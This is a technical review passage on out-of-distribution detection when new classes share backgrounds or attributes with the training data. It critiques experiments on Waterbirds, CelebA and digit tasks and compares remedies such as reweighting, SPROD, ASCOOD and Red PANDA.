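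The comparison with unrelated images has a more serious weakness. House numbers have almost nothing in common with celebrity portraits, while a bald man differs from other men in CelebA mainly in his hair. He would probably be harder to detect than a house number even if the classifier ignored gender. Zhang and Ranganath state that such a comparison assumes both kinds of OOD image differ equally from the training classes, but house numbers clearly differ more than bald men do.

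On Waterbirds at r = 0.5, the detector accepts 60% of the landscapes but only 19% of the unrelated images. Labels and backgrounds are uncorrelated in training at this setting, so correlation can't explain the 41-point gap, which suggests how much general similarity matters. At r = 0.9, the gap narrows to 23 points because misses increase faster on unrelated images. AUROC, however, falls more for landscapes (by 0.087) than for unrelated images (by 0.060 on average).

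A fairer comparison would keep the new class the same and change only its surroundings, for example by pasting the same boats onto water and into kitchens. There would probably still be a gap, because in the kitchen images the background is unfamiliar as well as the boat. A detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar would therefore do better on them, even without relying on any correlation. To isolate the effect of the correlation, a tester should keep the test images fixed and change the training set.

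### The age of the bald men

Bald men tend to be older than other men, and many have some hair at the sides, which may be grey. The classifier could label them grey-haired because of wrinkles or the grey hair itself, without using gender. If a man does have grey hair at the sides, the label is correct, and it is doubtful whether his photograph should count as OOD.

Gender alone doesn't determine the classifier's label when the hair is visible. Men without grey hair make up 8.5% of the training images, and the classifier gets 95.8% of ID images right. If the test images have the same proportions, it can mislabel at most about half of these men as grey-haired, even if all its errors are on them. It labels the bald men grey-haired 86.5% of the time. Perhaps it uses gender only when it finds no hair, but age and hair at the sides would also explain the difference.

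Ming and colleagues also plotted the network's feature vectors in two dimensions. Men and women were well mixed within each hair class, and the bald men lay between the classes, partly overlapping them. The network therefore doesn't seem to sort faces mainly by gender, although such plots can distort distances.

A simple control would be to train another classifier on 1,262 images from each of the four cells, 5,048 in all, and test it on the same bald men. For a fair comparison, the correlated training set would have to be cut to the same size. If the new classifier still classified about 86% of them as grey-haired, the correlation with gender could not be the cause of those classifications.

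Reversing the correlation would give a sharper test. If most of the grey-haired people in training were women, a classifier that relied on gender should tend to classify bald men as "not grey", while one that relied on wrinkles or side hair should still classify them as grey-haired. A tester could also use CelebA's labels to select bald men marked as young and not grey-haired. Ming and colleagues report none of these controls.

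### The replication with blond hair

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the three tasks with some changes. Their CelebA classifier separated blond hair from other hair, with bald people again as the shared-nuisance images. They used 5,548 training images at every correlation strength, so the size of the dataset could not affect the comparison. As in Ming and colleagues' results, output-based scores did worse on shared-nuisance images as the correlation grew. In Zhang and Ranganath's tests, these scores sometimes did no better than chance. The Mahalanobis distance was more stable but generally poor.

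Zhang and Ranganath give three reasons why their absolute numbers differ from those of Ming and colleagues. They changed the hair colour, computed the Mahalanobis distance from the penultimate layer alone, and used different Waterbirds images. A program generates the Waterbirds dataset partly at random, so the images depend on the random seed. When Zhang and Ranganath generated the dataset with four different seeds, the AUROC of the same ordinary detector varied drastically. The two papers nearly agree in one setting, energy on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, where Zhang and Ranganath report an AUROC of 0.821 and Ming and colleagues report 0.810.

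Sensitivity to the seed further weakens the Waterbirds trend. Like Ming and colleagues, Zhang and Ranganath generated a separate dataset for each correlation strength, so a difference between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 could come partly from one set of images being harder than the other. If Ming and colleagues' four runs shared one dataset per setting, the interval of −7 to 36 is too narrow, because training several networks on the same dataset doesn't reveal differences between datasets.

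In other respects, the replication is stronger evidence than the original, because its digit task has a well-matched comparison. The training digits are 0 and 1 in red or green, the shared-nuisance images are other digits in red or green, and the unrelated images are the digits 2 to 9 in blue. As r rose from 0.7 to 0.9, MSP's AUROC for the blue digits rose from 0.736 to 0.850, while detection of the red and green ones got worse. On CelebA, the AUROC for house numbers barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.941, while detection of bald people got worse. Both results would be expected if the classifier's reliance on the shared attribute causes the misses. On Waterbirds, though, the AUROC for house numbers also fell, from 0.970 to 0.915.

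The digit classifier's accuracy supports the same explanation. In this task the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time, so at r = 0.9 colour predicts the label better. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy fell from 69.7% at r = 0.7 to 48.9% at r = 0.9, about the same as guessing. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on colour, so it would tend to treat a red 7 like any other red digit.

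The blond-hair task doesn't settle the question about bald men. Being male is correlated with the label "not blond" in its training set, and that label is also correct for a bald man. The classifier could therefore confidently predict "not blond" because of his gender, the absence of blond hair, or grey hair at the sides. If the "not blond" training images include some bald men, photographs of bald men are also not new to the classifier.

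### Later tests

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, again tested the grey-hair classifier on bald men and repeated the Waterbirds test at r ≈ 0.9. The unrelated images for Waterbirds came from five different collections, mostly of natural photographs. The energy score accepted 59.2% of the landscapes and 50.5% of the unrelated images, a gap of 9 points, compared with 23 in Ming and colleagues' experiment at r = 0.9. The gap narrowed because the landscapes were easier to detect, and a different random draw of the dataset could be one reason. The unrelated images were about as hard as those in the earlier experiment, where the detector accepted 51.3% of a different set.

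The choice of comparison images matters much more for the Mahalanobis distance. Regmi found that a version combining several layers accepted 49.7% of the unrelated images and 62.2% of the landscapes. Ming and colleagues had reported 0.80% for unrelated images, though at r = 0.7. With the penultimate layer alone, the detector accepted 48.4% of the unrelated images and 93.6% of the landscapes, about as many landscapes as random scores would accept.

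*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tested its own method and eleven existing ones on five datasets. Most of the tests used ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet, without training its features further on each task. With the same unrelated images of house numbers and scenes that Ming and colleagues had used, the Mahalanobis distance accepted none of them on Waterbirds, even at r = 0.9. This suggests that the earlier 0.80% was due more to how easy those images are to reject than to the detector.

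The table shows the FPR95 of four of the methods on shared-nuisance images.

| Shared-nuisance images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 87.9% | 89.2% | 49.2% | 4.8% |
| Bald men, blond-hair task | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Urban or country scenes without the car | 97.3% | 95.5% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| Animals left out of training | 83.8% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 79.9% |
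| ImageNet cues without the object | 74.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 70.4% |

The nearest-neighbour distance performs almost perfectly on the landscape test, so ResNet-50's general-purpose features evidently contain enough information to detect that the bird is missing. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for feature-based scores. Raising the correlation from 50% to 90% also generally made detection worse, with a larger effect on output-based scores. This supports the trend that the original four runs left uncertain.

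Bald men remain very hard to detect. All twelve methods accepted at least 93.7% of them, so none did much better than random scores. Regmi's energy detector accepted only 55.2% in the grey-hair task, but that experiment differed in the hair colour, the network and the training, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences lowered the rate.

The last two datasets are closer to what a detector might be given in use. One has photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight kinds of surroundings, with two kinds of animal left out of training each time. If foxes are left out, a fox on snow is a new object in a familiar place, whereas an empty landscape only lacks an object. The other has real photographs of objects that ImageNet classifiers mistake for a class often seen with them, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on both datasets, although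 it did better on Waterbirds. The advantage that Ming and colleagues found for feature-based scores therefore doesn't extend to every test with shared attributes.

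## Why shared attributes hide new classes, and attempted remedies

According to Zhang and Ranganath, a familiar background can cause output-based and feature-based scores to fail in different ways. Output-based scores fail when the classifier's logits depend mainly on the nuisance attribute. If a classifier tells waterbirds from landbirds mainly by background, an empty lake gets nearly the same logits as a duck on a lake, and no formula applied to those logits can separate the two. An image of a kitchen shows neither water nor land, so its logits may differ and the detector may still flag it. The stronger the correlation, the more the background helps to predict the label, which would explain why these scores perform worse as r rises.

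Feature-based scores can fail even if the logits depend only on the bird, because the feature vector may also encode the background. To test whether it does, Zhang and Ranganath trained a second model to recognize the background from the feature vectors of ordinary Waterbirds classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.921 at r = 0.7 and 0.935 at r = 0.9. The features therefore encode the background at both correlation strengths, which is consistent with the finding that the Mahalanobis distance often performs poorly but its performance changes little with the correlation.

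Features that a new class shares with the training data can hide a feature that differs. Suppose a single training class has uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs by 3 in the one feature that describes the object. If the detector uses only that feature and accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, the Mahalanobis distance flags 85% of the new class. Adding 100 background features with the same distribution in both classes reduces this to 16%, because they add random variation to every image's score. If the background is also new and shifts each of those 100 features by 1, the detector flags nearly all the images.

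The distance in this example uses the correct means and variances, so more training data would not help. Zhang and Ranganath's point that a perfect estimate of the ID feature distribution would still expose a new class does not apply here, because the two classes overlap. It holds when the new class has features that no ID image has.

### A Gaussian model of a misleading background

Ming and colleagues use a simple model to show how a background can produce a confident label without any help from the object. The label $y$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $\eta$ is the share of waterbirds. The features of the bird, $z_{\text{inv}}$, and of its surroundings, $z_e$, follow Gaussian distributions whose means change sign with the label:

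$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\,\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\,\sigma_e^2I)$$

The subscript $e$ stands for an environment, such as one photographer's archive. The bird features behave the same way in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ can vary.

For a single feature $x$ with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities is

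$$\frac{(x+\mu)^2-(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x$$

The best classifier therefore gives each feature a weight of $2\mu/\sigma^2$. For a background feature, this weight usually changes from one archive to the next. We might expect a training method to drop such features if it looks for a classifier that is optimal in every environment.

However, a combination of background features can have the same weight everywhere. Suppose that waterbird photographs have an average blueness of 2 and an average of 1 for ripples in one archive, and 1 and 2 in the other, with all variances equal to 1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both archives. Ming and colleagues prove that such a combination always exists if there are no more environments than background features and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. In that case some vector $p$ of length one and some positive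 number $\beta$ satisfy $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2=\beta$ in every environment. The classifier that uses this combination as well as the bird has the log odds

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=-1)}=\frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}+2\beta\,p^\top z_e+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Now replace the bird with something whose features, $z_{\text{out}}$, are orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so that they favour neither class. The first term is then zero, and only the background and the class frequencies remain. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, an input of this kind gets exactly that confidence if

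$$p^\top z_e=\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

If the classes are equally common and $\beta=1$, the classifier assigns a 99% probability of waterbird to an image with no evidence of either bird and a background value of $p^\top z_e=\tfrac12\log 99\approx2.30$.

The theorem proves that such inputs exist but doesn't give their frequency, which depends on $\beta$. The table assumes that $\sigma_e=1$ and that empty water scenes have the same background features as waterbird photographs.

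| β | Background value needed for 99% | Average value in waterbird photographs | Empty water scenes with at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 0.5 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 1 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2 | 80% |

The theorem also does not imply that every detector fails. Suppose that $\beta=1$, both standard deviations are 1 and $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ has length 2. About a tenth of the empty water scenes get 99% confidence, but the bird adds 8 to the average waterbird's log odds, so maximum softmax probability (MSP) still separates birds from empty scenes with an AUROC of about 0.95. A feature-based score might do even better, because $z_{\text{out}}$ can be orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ but far from both class means.

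A classifier that ignored the background would give these inputs a probability of 0.5 if the classes are equally common and the orthogonality assumption holds. The assumption might fail for a boat with a neck-shaped prow, because its features could resemble a waterbird's and make the classifier confident. Removing the background's influence therefore eliminates only one cause of confident errors on new classes.

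### Training for new environments

Domain generalization methods train a classifier to stay accurate in environments missing from the training set. Ming and colleagues tried five of these methods, treating the nuisance attribute as the environment, and used the energy score to detect shared-nuisance OOD images. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training method | What it encourages | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 |
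|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Low average error | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| IRM | Features with one best classifier for all environments | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| REx | Similar error in all environments | 0.813 | 0.819 |
| GDRO | Low error in the worst group | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| DANN | Features that don't reveal the environment | 0.811 | 0.823 |
| CDANN | The same, within each class | 0.821 | 0.829 |

On Waterbirds, the standard deviations over four runs range from 0.035 to 0.062, so none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. Ming and colleagues consider the results consistent with their model, in which a classifier can satisfy an invariance requirement and still use the background.

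Zhang and Ranganath attribute more of the failure to how the experiment defines environments. If water and land are the environments, no background occurs in both. A network that recognizes the background can in effect apply one rule over water and another over land, so IRM and REx do little to constrain it. Both methods need environments with the same backgrounds but different correlations, such as r = 0.7 and r = 0.9.

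GDRO faces a similar objection. If its groups are water images and land images, giving one group more weight leaves the share of waterbirds within each group unchanged. Zhang and Ranganath say that the published code underlying the experiment uses groups of this kind. Ming and colleagues instead describe a group for each combination of bird and background, which would avoid the problem. Even then, GDRO can stop improving the easier groups once the worst group stops improving, but an output-based detector works best when the classifier is confident about all ID images.

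DANN trains the features to be independent of the background in the training data, which can destroy information about the bird. Suppose the classes are balanced and r = 0.9, so 90% of the birds on water and 10% of those on land are waterbirds. If the features are independent of the background, any classifier that uses them must predict "waterbird" for the same share $q$ of images on water and on land. It then misclassifies at least $|0.9-q|$ of the water images and $|q-0.1|$ of the land images. These add up to at least 0.8, so the average error is at least 40%, however clearly the photographs show the birds. The minimum is 20% at r = 0.7 and 50% under perfect correlation, the same as guessing.

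### Weighting images to remove the correlation

Zhang and Ranganath's own approach, nuisance-aware OOD detection, first removes the correlation from the training data. If $y$ is the label and $z$ the nuisance value, each training image gets the weight

$$w=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}$$

With balanced classes and r = 0.9, this gives the standard weights described earlier, 0.56 for images in the common cells and 5 for images in the rare cells. All four cells then count equally, so the background contains no information about the bird and a classifier gains nothing on average by relying on it.

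The weights give a few images a large influence. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $n$ weighted images are equivalent to about $4r(1-r)\,n$ equally weighted ones. The factor $4r(1-r)$ is 0.84 at r = 0.7, 0.36 at r = 0.9 and 0.04 at r = 0.99.

When the correlation is perfect, the rare cells are empty, so the factor is zero. Every training image gets the same weight, 0.5, and the weighting changes nothing. The missing images would have to come from elsewhere. BackMix, one of the methods that Zohrabi and colleagues review, makes new training images by replacing an image's background with patches from another image and keeping the original label.

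The theory behind the weights also excludes this case. It covers distributions that have the same combinations of label and nuisance as the training data and differ from it only in how the two are related. If the image reveals its nuisance value and these distributions are varied enough, the ideal classifier for the weighted data has the best worst-case performance across them. This guarantee is about classifying birds. Zhang and Ranganath expect it to lead to better detection of empty lakes, but they don't prove it.

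On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.821 with ordinary training and 0.869 with weighting, each with a standard error of 0.016 over four runs. Zhang and Ranganath call the improvement statistically significant, but if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −0.01 to 0.10, which includes zero. They provide stronger support by repeating the experiment on four separately generated Waterbirds datasets, where weighting consistently improved MSP. Weighting also improved MSP on the digit and hair-colour tasks.

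Breaking the correlation is a less certain explanation for the improvement on Waterbirds. One bird class is much larger than the other, and the weights in this experiment also balanced the classes, which might affect detection by itself. At r = 0.7, weighting also did not raise accuracy on a balanced test set (93.1% before, 92.9% after). Accuracy should have risen if the classifier had become much less dependent on the background. On the digit task at r = 0.9, where the ordinary classifier had clearly learned colour, accuracy did rise, from 48.9% to 75.9%. A control with weights that balance only the classes would help settle the question for birds.

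The method requires someone to know the nuisance in advance, though not necessarily to label it. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath trained a separate network to predict the bird from the outer border of each image and used its predictions as $p(y\mid z)$. This worked about as well as using the true background labels. But the weighting corrects only for the chosen nuisance, so in the hair-colour tasks, weighting by gender would not remove a correlation between hair colour and age.

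### Removing the nuisance from the features

Weighting alone leaves the background in the feature vector. The AUROC for recognizing the background from the features was 0.921 with ordinary training and 0.923 with weighting at r = 0.7. For feature-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty to the weighted training loss:

$$\mathcal L_w+\lambda\,I_w\bigl(z;\,h(x),y\bigr)$$

Here $I_w$ is the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair (feature vector, label), computed on the weighted data. It is zero if knowing the features and the label gives no information about the nuisance. Because bird type and background are no longer correlated in the weighted data, the features can be independent of the background without losing information about the bird.

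Including the label in the pair prevents a less obvious failure. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, $y$ and $z$ are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a one-number feature adds them, subtracting 1 if the sum exceeds 1. This feature is independent of $z$, but the feature and label together determine $z$. For example, if the label is 0.3 and the feature is 0.7, $z$ must be 0.4. For a new class with $y$ between −1 and 0, half of the feature values fall between 0 and 1, where ID images lie. The feature $h=y$ separates the classes perfectly and, unlike the sum, satisfies the stricter condition.

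To estimate the penalty, another network predicts the nuisance from the features and the label. This network must be retrained after each training step of the classifier, which takes a lot of computation. The penalty also doesn't remove the nuisance completely. At r = 0.7 on Waterbirds, the AUROC for recognizing the background fell only to 0.740.

The penalty generally improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance on birds and hair colour, though results for hair colour at r = 0.9 varied widely between runs. It did not help on the digit task, where the label matches the digit only 75% of the time. Each class therefore contains both digits, and features that describe only the digit form two clusters per class. The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as one cluster and puts its centre between the two.

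The penalty can also harm output-based scores. On Waterbirds at r = 0.9, MSP detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.963 after weighting alone and 0.698 after adding the penalty. A user must therefore choose the detection score before training the classifier.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that features that satisfy CDANN's condition also satisfy their own condition in the weighted data. They use this to explain why CDANN's outputs are suboptimal, but the same proof suggests that its features could work well with the Mahalanobis distance. Ming and colleagues tested CDANN only with the energy score, so their results don't show whether they do.

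### Giving each class several prototypes

Zohrabi and colleagues' method, SPROD, doesn't require anyone to name the nuisance. It takes feature vectors from an already trained network, scales them to length one and summarizes each class by one or more prototypes, which are average feature vectors. It builds them in three stages:

1. Average the training images of each class to get one prototype per class.
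2. Assign every training image to the class with the nearest prototype. Within each true class, make one prototype from the images assigned correctly and one from each group of images mistaken for the same other class.
3. Move each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, then recompute the averages.

The detection score is the distance to the nearest prototype. The method uses classification errors to find rare combinations of bird and background without background labels, assuming that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird probably has land behind it.

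A simplified example, without the scaling, shows why this can help. Suppose each image has one feature for the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (2 for water, −2 for land). At r = 0.9, the average waterbird is at (1, 1.6) and the average landbird is at (−1, −1.6). An empty lake, at (0, 2), is 1.08 from the nearest average. A waterbird on land, at (1, −2), is 2.04 from its nearest average, so the detector ranks a bird from a training class as more unusual than a scene without a bird. Because the average nearest to waterbirds on land is the landbirds', stage 2 gives them a separate prototype. Their distance to the nearest prototype is then 0, less than the lake's distance of 1.

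If the background feature is only 1 or −1, the waterbird on land is 1.80 from its own class average and 2.01 from the other. The first stage therefore classifies it correctly, so no second prototype appears and the lake still looks more normal, at 1.02. Real features vary, so some rare images would probably be misclassified, and stage 3 could gather others around them. Still, the method can find a rare group only if the background is strong enough to cause errors.

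SPROD had the highest AUROC on all five of Zohrabi and colleagues' shared-nuisance tests.

| Shared-nuisance images | SPROD | Best of eleven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Bald men, blond-hair task | 0.616 | 0.578 |
| Urban or country scenes without the car | 0.974 | 0.918 |
| Animals left out of training | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| ImageNet cues without the object | 0.853 | 0.852 |

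SPROD averaged 0.850, against 0.803 for nearest neighbours, the next-best method overall. On three of the tests, some existing method came within 0.002 of SPROD. SPROD's advantage is that it did well on every test without any settings to tune. It also had the highest average when Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten different networks, at 0.861 against 0.807 for nearest neighbours.

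The clearest gain is on UrbanCars, which has two nuisance attributes. The classifier separates urban cars from country cars, and the background and an object beside the car each match the car 95% of the time. Of 3,996 country cars in training, 3,606 have a country background and a country object, 380 have one mismatch and 10 have two. The OOD images show a background and an object but no car. At the usual threshold, SPROD wrongly accepted 19.0% of them, about half the 39.0% accepted by the Mahalanobis distance, the best of the other methods. SPROD achieved this even though, with two classes, it makes at most two prototypes per class, so the three rare kinds of country car have to share one.

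Zohrabi and colleagues also used SPROD to compare types of score on the same features and prototypes. Converting the distances to softmax probabilities made detection much worse, particularly on tasks with two classes, which supports using the distances directly. Softmax keeps only the differences between distances, so an image far from every prototype can get as high a probability as one close to its own prototype.

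SPROD needs at least a few images of the rare combinations, so it too fails when the correlation is perfect. It also aims to treat those combinations as in-distribution, which is correct when only new classes count as OOD. But a detector that accepted every rare combination would fail the test of Madras and colleagues.

### Making outliers from the training images

Regmi also avoids nuisance labels, by training the classifier on artificial OOD images. The method, ASCOOD, is meant to create these by destroying the bird in a training photograph while keeping the background. It computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the pixels, which measures how strongly each pixel affects that logit. For Waterbirds, it selects the 10% of pixel values with the largest gradients and adds a large multiple of the gradient to them. A small step in this direction would only make the classifier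 more confident in the correct label, but Regmi's step is large enough to ruin the object. The resulting image may still get a high logit for the class.

The classifier then learns from both versions of the photograph. With $x'$ as the altered image and $u$ as equal probabilities for all classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x')\,\|\,u\bigr)$$

The first term rewards the correct label for the original, and the second rewards uncertainty about the altered copy. ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to the same length, so the network can't become more confident by producing longer vectors.

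On Waterbirds at r ≈ 0.9, ASCOOD accepted 11.4% of the empty landscapes (AUROC 0.975), while ordinary training with MSP accepted 60.4% (AUROC 0.772). Part of the difference comes from the detection score, because ASCOOD used ODIN, which reached an AUROC of 0.849 with an ordinary classifier. Regmi also tuned ODIN on a validation set of OOD images, which a user may not have. Classification accuracy barely changed (93.6% against 93.7%).

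ASCOOD trains on bird photographs with the bird destroyed, which are very close to empty landscapes, so this test suits the method. A classifier that Regmi trained with photographs of cars as the outliers accepted 33.3% of the landscapes, against 12.2% for ASCOOD in the same comparison. Outliers that keep the familiar background therefore seem to help more than unrelated ones. There is some evidence that the benefit extends to new objects. When Regmi held out some types of aircraft, ASCOOD detected them with an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.868 for the best other method. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it gave 0.836.

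On the grey-hair task, the AUROC for bald men rose from 0.825 with MSP to 0.865. Regmi made the outliers for this task by adding random noise instead of the gradient, so the result is not evidence that the gradient step helps.

ASCOOD depends on the classifier to locate the object. If the classifier relies on the water, the largest gradients may fall on the water, and the altered image will keep the bird. Training would then lower the classifier's confidence on waterbirds whose background has changed. Regmi acknowledges that the method may not produce true outliers early in training, before the classifier has learned the classes. At r ≈ 0.9, the rare cells can correct a reliance on the background as training continues. Under perfect correlation, nothing would correct it. In the gender classifier of Madras and colleagues, the largest gradients would probably fall on the glasses, and the altered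 image would keep the rest of the face.

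## Reacting to one attribute while ignoring another

A good remedy for shared backgrounds would make a detector react to the object in an image and ignore the background. A single AUROC can't show whether a detector does both, because it pools images that depart from the training set in different ways.

Suppose a camera photographs parts on an assembly line, and every training image shows an undamaged part in the usual lighting. The operator wants to be warned about damaged parts in any lighting. In this invented example, the detector's scores for each group of images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the mean shown.

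| Test images | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound part, usual lighting (familiar) | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged part, usual lighting | 2 | 1.1 |
| Sound part, new lighting | 0 | 1.1 |
| Damaged part, new lighting | 2 | 1.1 |

If the last three groups are equally large, each detector distinguishes them from the familiar images with an overall AUROC of 0.78. Detector 1 gets 0.92 for each of the two groups of damaged parts and 0.50 for sound parts in new lighting, which average to 0.78. Detector 2 reacts to anything unfamiliar and gets 0.78 for every group. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, Detector 1 flags 64% of the damaged parts and 5% of the sound parts in new lighting, while Detector 2 flags 29% of each. A detector that reacted only to lighting could also have an AUROC of 0.78 but would be useless to the operator.

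### Three scores instead of one

The Red PANDA benchmarks address this problem with three AUROCs. To build a benchmark, Cohen and colleagues start with a dataset that has several labelled attributes and choose one as the nuisance. They hold out some values of a relevant attribute, such as certain car models, as true anomalies. They then remove some combinations of a normal value and a nuisance value from the training set. These combinations become the pseudo-anomalies, which a detector should accept even though they are new. The table shows what each AUROC compares and what the two invented detectors would score if all four groups were equally large.

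| Score | Comparison | Ideal | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (AD) | True anomalies against all normal images | 1 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Pseudo-anomaly (PA) | Pseudo-anomalies against familiar images | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Relative abnormality (RA) | True anomalies against pseudo-anomalies | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The normal images in the AD-score include the pseudo-anomalies. If these make up a share $w$ of the normal test images, and $A$ is the AUROC for true anomalies against familiar images alone, then

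$$\text{AD}=w\cdot\text{RA}+(1-w)\,A$$

When $w$ is small, a detector can confuse pseudo-anomalies with true anomalies and still get a high AD-score. A good PA-score isn't enough either, since random scores would get exactly 0.5.

### Results on cars, toys and shoes

Cars3D shows 183 car models from different angles. Cohen and colleagues used the camera angle as the nuisance and held out five models as true anomalies. For each of 24 horizontal angles, they also removed one other model from the training set at that angle only. SmallNORB shows 50 toys, including animals, planes and trucks. They again used the camera angle as the nuisance, with one toy from each of five categories as a true anomaly and one pseudo-anomaly for each of 18 angles. In Edges2Shoes, the set of shoe photographs and sketches, slippers are the true anomalies and the type of image is the nuisance.

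The Red PANDA paper compares its method with several detectors that receive no information about the nuisance attribute. Two of these use a network pretrained on ImageNet and measure an image's distance to the nearest normal images. One leaves the network's features unchanged, and the other, the mean-shifted detector, first adapts them to the normal images.

| Dataset | Detector | AD | PA | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
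| Cars3D | Unchanged features | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D | Mean-shifted | 0.943 | 0.595 | 0.917 |
| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB | Unchanged features | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB | Mean-shifted | 0.948 | 0.870 | 0.811 |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes | Unchanged features | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Edges2Shoes | Mean-shifted | 0.486 | 0.790 | 0.386 |
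| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

On SmallNORB, the mean-shifted detector and Red PANDA have nearly the same AD-score, but the mean-shifted detector reacts strongly to a familiar toy at a new angle. This has little effect on its AD-score because pseudo-anomalies make up only about 13% of the normal test images. They account for 18 of the 810 combinations of normal toy and angle, and the test set includes all of them but only 15% of the other normal images. By the formula above, the AUROC against familiar images alone is about 0.97 for the mean-shifted detector and 0.95 for Red PANDA. If half the normal test images had been pseudo-anomalies, the AD-scores would have been about 0.89 and 0.95.

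CSI, a detector that learns its features only from the normal images, had the best PA-score on SmallNORB (0.556) but an AD-score of only 0.618. Cohen and colleagues think it treated pseudo-anomalies as normal because its features carried too little information to distinguish any unfamiliar toys.

The paper's text and table disagree about Edges2Shoes. The text cites the RA-score as evidence that Red PANDA still gives pseudo-anomalies higher scores than true anomalies. But the RA-score is 0.719, which means that a random true anomaly outscores a random pseudo-anomaly 72% of the time. The other two scores support the table. If pseudo-anomalies tended to outscore slippers, which are the true anomalies here, slippers should be no easier to distinguish from familiar images than pseudo-anomalies are. The AUROC for slippers should then be at most about 0.711, the value for pseudo-anomalies, but the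 AD-score puts it at 0.781. The claim in the text is probably a slip, since it would be correct for three of the four other methods compared, whose RA-scores lie between 0.386 and 0.455.

Red PANDA clearly does best on this dataset overall, but its PA-score is far from 0.5 and worse than the 0.631 for unchanged features. However, comparing PA-scores favours a detector that can't find slippers at all.

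### Training a network to ignore an attribute

Red PANDA needs a nuisance label for every training image, but no labels for the attributes that matter. The nuisance labels can be easy to obtain. For example, CLIP, which matches images with text, distinguished the shoe photographs from the sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

The method starts from a network trained on ImageNet and adapts it with a contrastive loss, which pushes the feature vectors of different images apart. Red PANDA compares only images with the same nuisance value $n$:

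$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=\log\sum_{n_i=n_j}e^{\operatorname{sim}(h(x_i),\,h(x_j))}$$

Here sim measures the similarity of two feature vectors, and the sum runs over pairs of different images. If gender were the nuisance, training would push apart the feature vectors of photographs within each group, women and men. Each group then tends to spread evenly over the same sphere of possible features. Once both groups have the same distribution, it is no longer possible to tell from a feature vector which group it came from.

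Two other losses keep the features informative. One makes the network give similar features to an image and a slightly altered copy, such as a blurred one. The other trains a second network to rebuild the image from its features and its nuisance label. Because the label supplies the nuisance value, the features need to carry only the remaining information about the image. The detection score is the distance to the nearest normal training image.

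Giving the groups the same distribution works well if they contain similar things. In Cars3D, the training images for each angle lack only one of the 178 normal models. In Edges2Shoes, the training sketches include sandals but no boots, and the training photographs include boots but no sandals. If both groups must fill the same space in the same proportions, some sandal sketches may end up where the boot photographs are. This could explain the weaker results. Cohen and colleagues expect performance to fall when the groups have little overlap.

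In the gender and eyeglasses data, the groups don't overlap at all, so removing glasses from the features would also remove gender.

### Keeping correlated attributes apart

Funke and colleagues studied this problem for classifiers. Their network splits its feature vector into two parts, $z_1$ for one attribute and $z_2$ for the other, and uses a separate linear classifier to predict each attribute from its part. A common way to separate the parts is to penalize their mutual information, $I(z_1;z_2)$, until they are independent. When the attributes are correlated, making the parts independent causes at least one of them to lose information about its attribute, much as DANN can lose information about the bird.

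Their alternative is to require independence only among images that share a label:

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two attributes. Among men, for example, the part for gender should carry no information about the part for smiling. The two parts can still be correlated across the whole dataset, as far as the labels are.

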